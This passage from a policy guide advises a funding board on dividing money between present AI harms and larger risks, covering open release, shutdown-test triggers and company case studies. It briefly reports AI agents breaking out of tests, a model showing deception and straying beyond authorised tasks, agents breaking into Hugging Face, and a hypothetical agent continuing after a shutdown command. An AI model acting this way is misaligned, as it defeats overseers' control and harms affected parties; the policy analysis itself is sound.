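Some measures reduce present harms and larger risks at once:

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on larger risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators hear about faulty decisions before thousands of people suffer them | Regulators see precursors, such as agents that break out of tests |
| Independent testing | Hospitals learn about biased software before they buy it | Developers learn about dangerous abilities before release |
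| Liability | Victims receive compensation | Careless testing becomes more expensive |
| Resilience | Public services keep working when software fails | Fewer people die in an attack or epidemic |

All four have limits. Companies may hide incidents, testers may miss faults, and no company could pay for the deaths of millions. Resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, helps a lot in catastrophes that people survive, but offers little protection against a superintelligence that has taken control.

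In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations can change. They build on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. The November 2026 essay also announces a research organisation that will study resilience, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is still a good one for a divided board, because backup systems and faster vaccine production are useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

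A project that is second best on both lists can do the most good for the money. Suppose $20 million would do five units of good against present harms if spent on legal aid, or five units against the larger risks if spent on shutdown tests. An independent testing laboratory at the same price might do three units on each side, or six in total. The board could fund the laboratory first and divide the remaining $80 million by the compromise shares, giving $46 million to present harms and $34 million to the larger risks. Applicants will soon learn to say that every project serves both aims, so the board should ask for a separate estimate of each benefit.

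### Where the two aims conflict

The clearest conflict is over open release, which means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Open release helps with present harms because outside researchers can examine the model for bias, hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to a company, and small firms depend less on a few large suppliers. But attackers can also download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

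The Federation of American Scientists wants safeguards on access to high-risk capabilities to give defenders time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond non-proliferation. If they are right, limits on open release delay access by months rather than preventing it permanently. The delay helps only if someone uses it to fix software or prepare vaccines, so a legislature that restricts release should pay for that work too.

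A possible compromise is to restrict only models that an independent laboratory finds can substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. Researchers could still study those models under supervision, and most models would stay open. A legislature could review the restriction every six months, since abilities that are dangerous today may matter less once defences improve.

Other conflicts are less obvious. Companies can detect more misuse by monitoring what users type, but this invades the privacy of users who do nothing wrong. Publishing a full safety test helps outsiders check it but may also show attackers which weakness to exploit. An expensive licensing system might slow down reckless developers while protecting the largest companies from competition. The board has to decide each of these conflicts on its merits and record who is made worse off, because adjusting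 its shares can't resolve them.

### Writing a trigger

Any split will go out of date, as the checkpoints for superintelligence have already shown. It can be updated using triggers, which are observations named in advance that oblige a decision-maker to change priorities. The Federation of American Scientists proposes tracking a few indicators, such as how long AI systems can work alone and how much AI research they do, and tying them to decisions.

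"We will reconsider if AI becomes dangerous" is not a trigger, because nobody could say when the condition is met. The board could adopt this one instead:

*If an independent laboratory finds that a widely used AI agent kept working after a shutdown command in at least 5 of 1,000 tests, and a second laboratory confirms this within 30 days, the board will move $10 million from present harms to shutdown research at its next meeting. Two-thirds of the members can stop the transfer if they publish their reasons.*

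The wording specifies what to measure, who measures it, what happens next and how the board can make an exception. Triggers should also move money towards present harms. For example, if an official inquiry finds that an automated system wrongly penalised more than 5,000 people, the board could move $10 million to legal aid. Without such a rule, money would flow only towards the larger risks, and supporters of work on present harms would have good reason to distrust the arrangement.

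Neither the company that made the system nor an applicant who would receive the money should check whether the condition has been met. The testers need to earn the same whatever they find, and they need the right to publish their results.

A trigger for automated AI research might go off too early if it relied only on tasks that are easy to score. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

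A trigger can also go off too late. If a laboratory reports every six months, confirming a result takes one month and paying a grant takes five, a year may pass between an ability's first appearance and the first new spending. For a fast-moving risk, the board should choose an earlier sign as the trigger.

More triggers mean a higher chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent triggers has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Requiring a second, independent test with the same 5% rate to confirm each alarm cuts this to about 2.5%. But if each test detects a real danger 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The board can accept more false alarms when the response is easy to reverse, such as holding back a payment for a month.

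### Two companies under pressure

Triggers are most likely to fail when acting on them would require a large sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei's defence of the change may be correct, since a company that stops alone could let a careless rival take the lead. But such a promise matters most when a company is under pressure from rivals, and Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

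In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

This doesn't show that OpenAI is the safer company. Shelving one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training for as long as the danger lasts, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it couldn't quickly replace.

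The comparison suggests that people are more likely to honour a trigger if the response is limited and temporary, and that the party bound by a trigger should not be able to cancel it alone. The legislature could write the fund's triggers into the law that created it, let the board tighten them immediately, and require 90 days' public notice before anyone loosens them.

### A checklist for the yearly review

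1. Update the figures for present harms, remove duplicate incidents, and estimate how much of each harm AI caused.
2. Update the evidence and the range of probabilities for each larger risk.
3. Ask what the last $5 million on each side achieved and what the next $5 million would buy.
4. Find out what other funders and government agencies have started or stopped paying for.
5. Consider projects that serve both aims first, with a separate estimate for each benefit.
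6. Recalculate the split under each view that board members seriously hold, and see how much it would lose if another view were right.
7. Check whether any trigger has gone off, whether it still measures the right thing, and who has tried to change it.
8. Publish the new split, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it.
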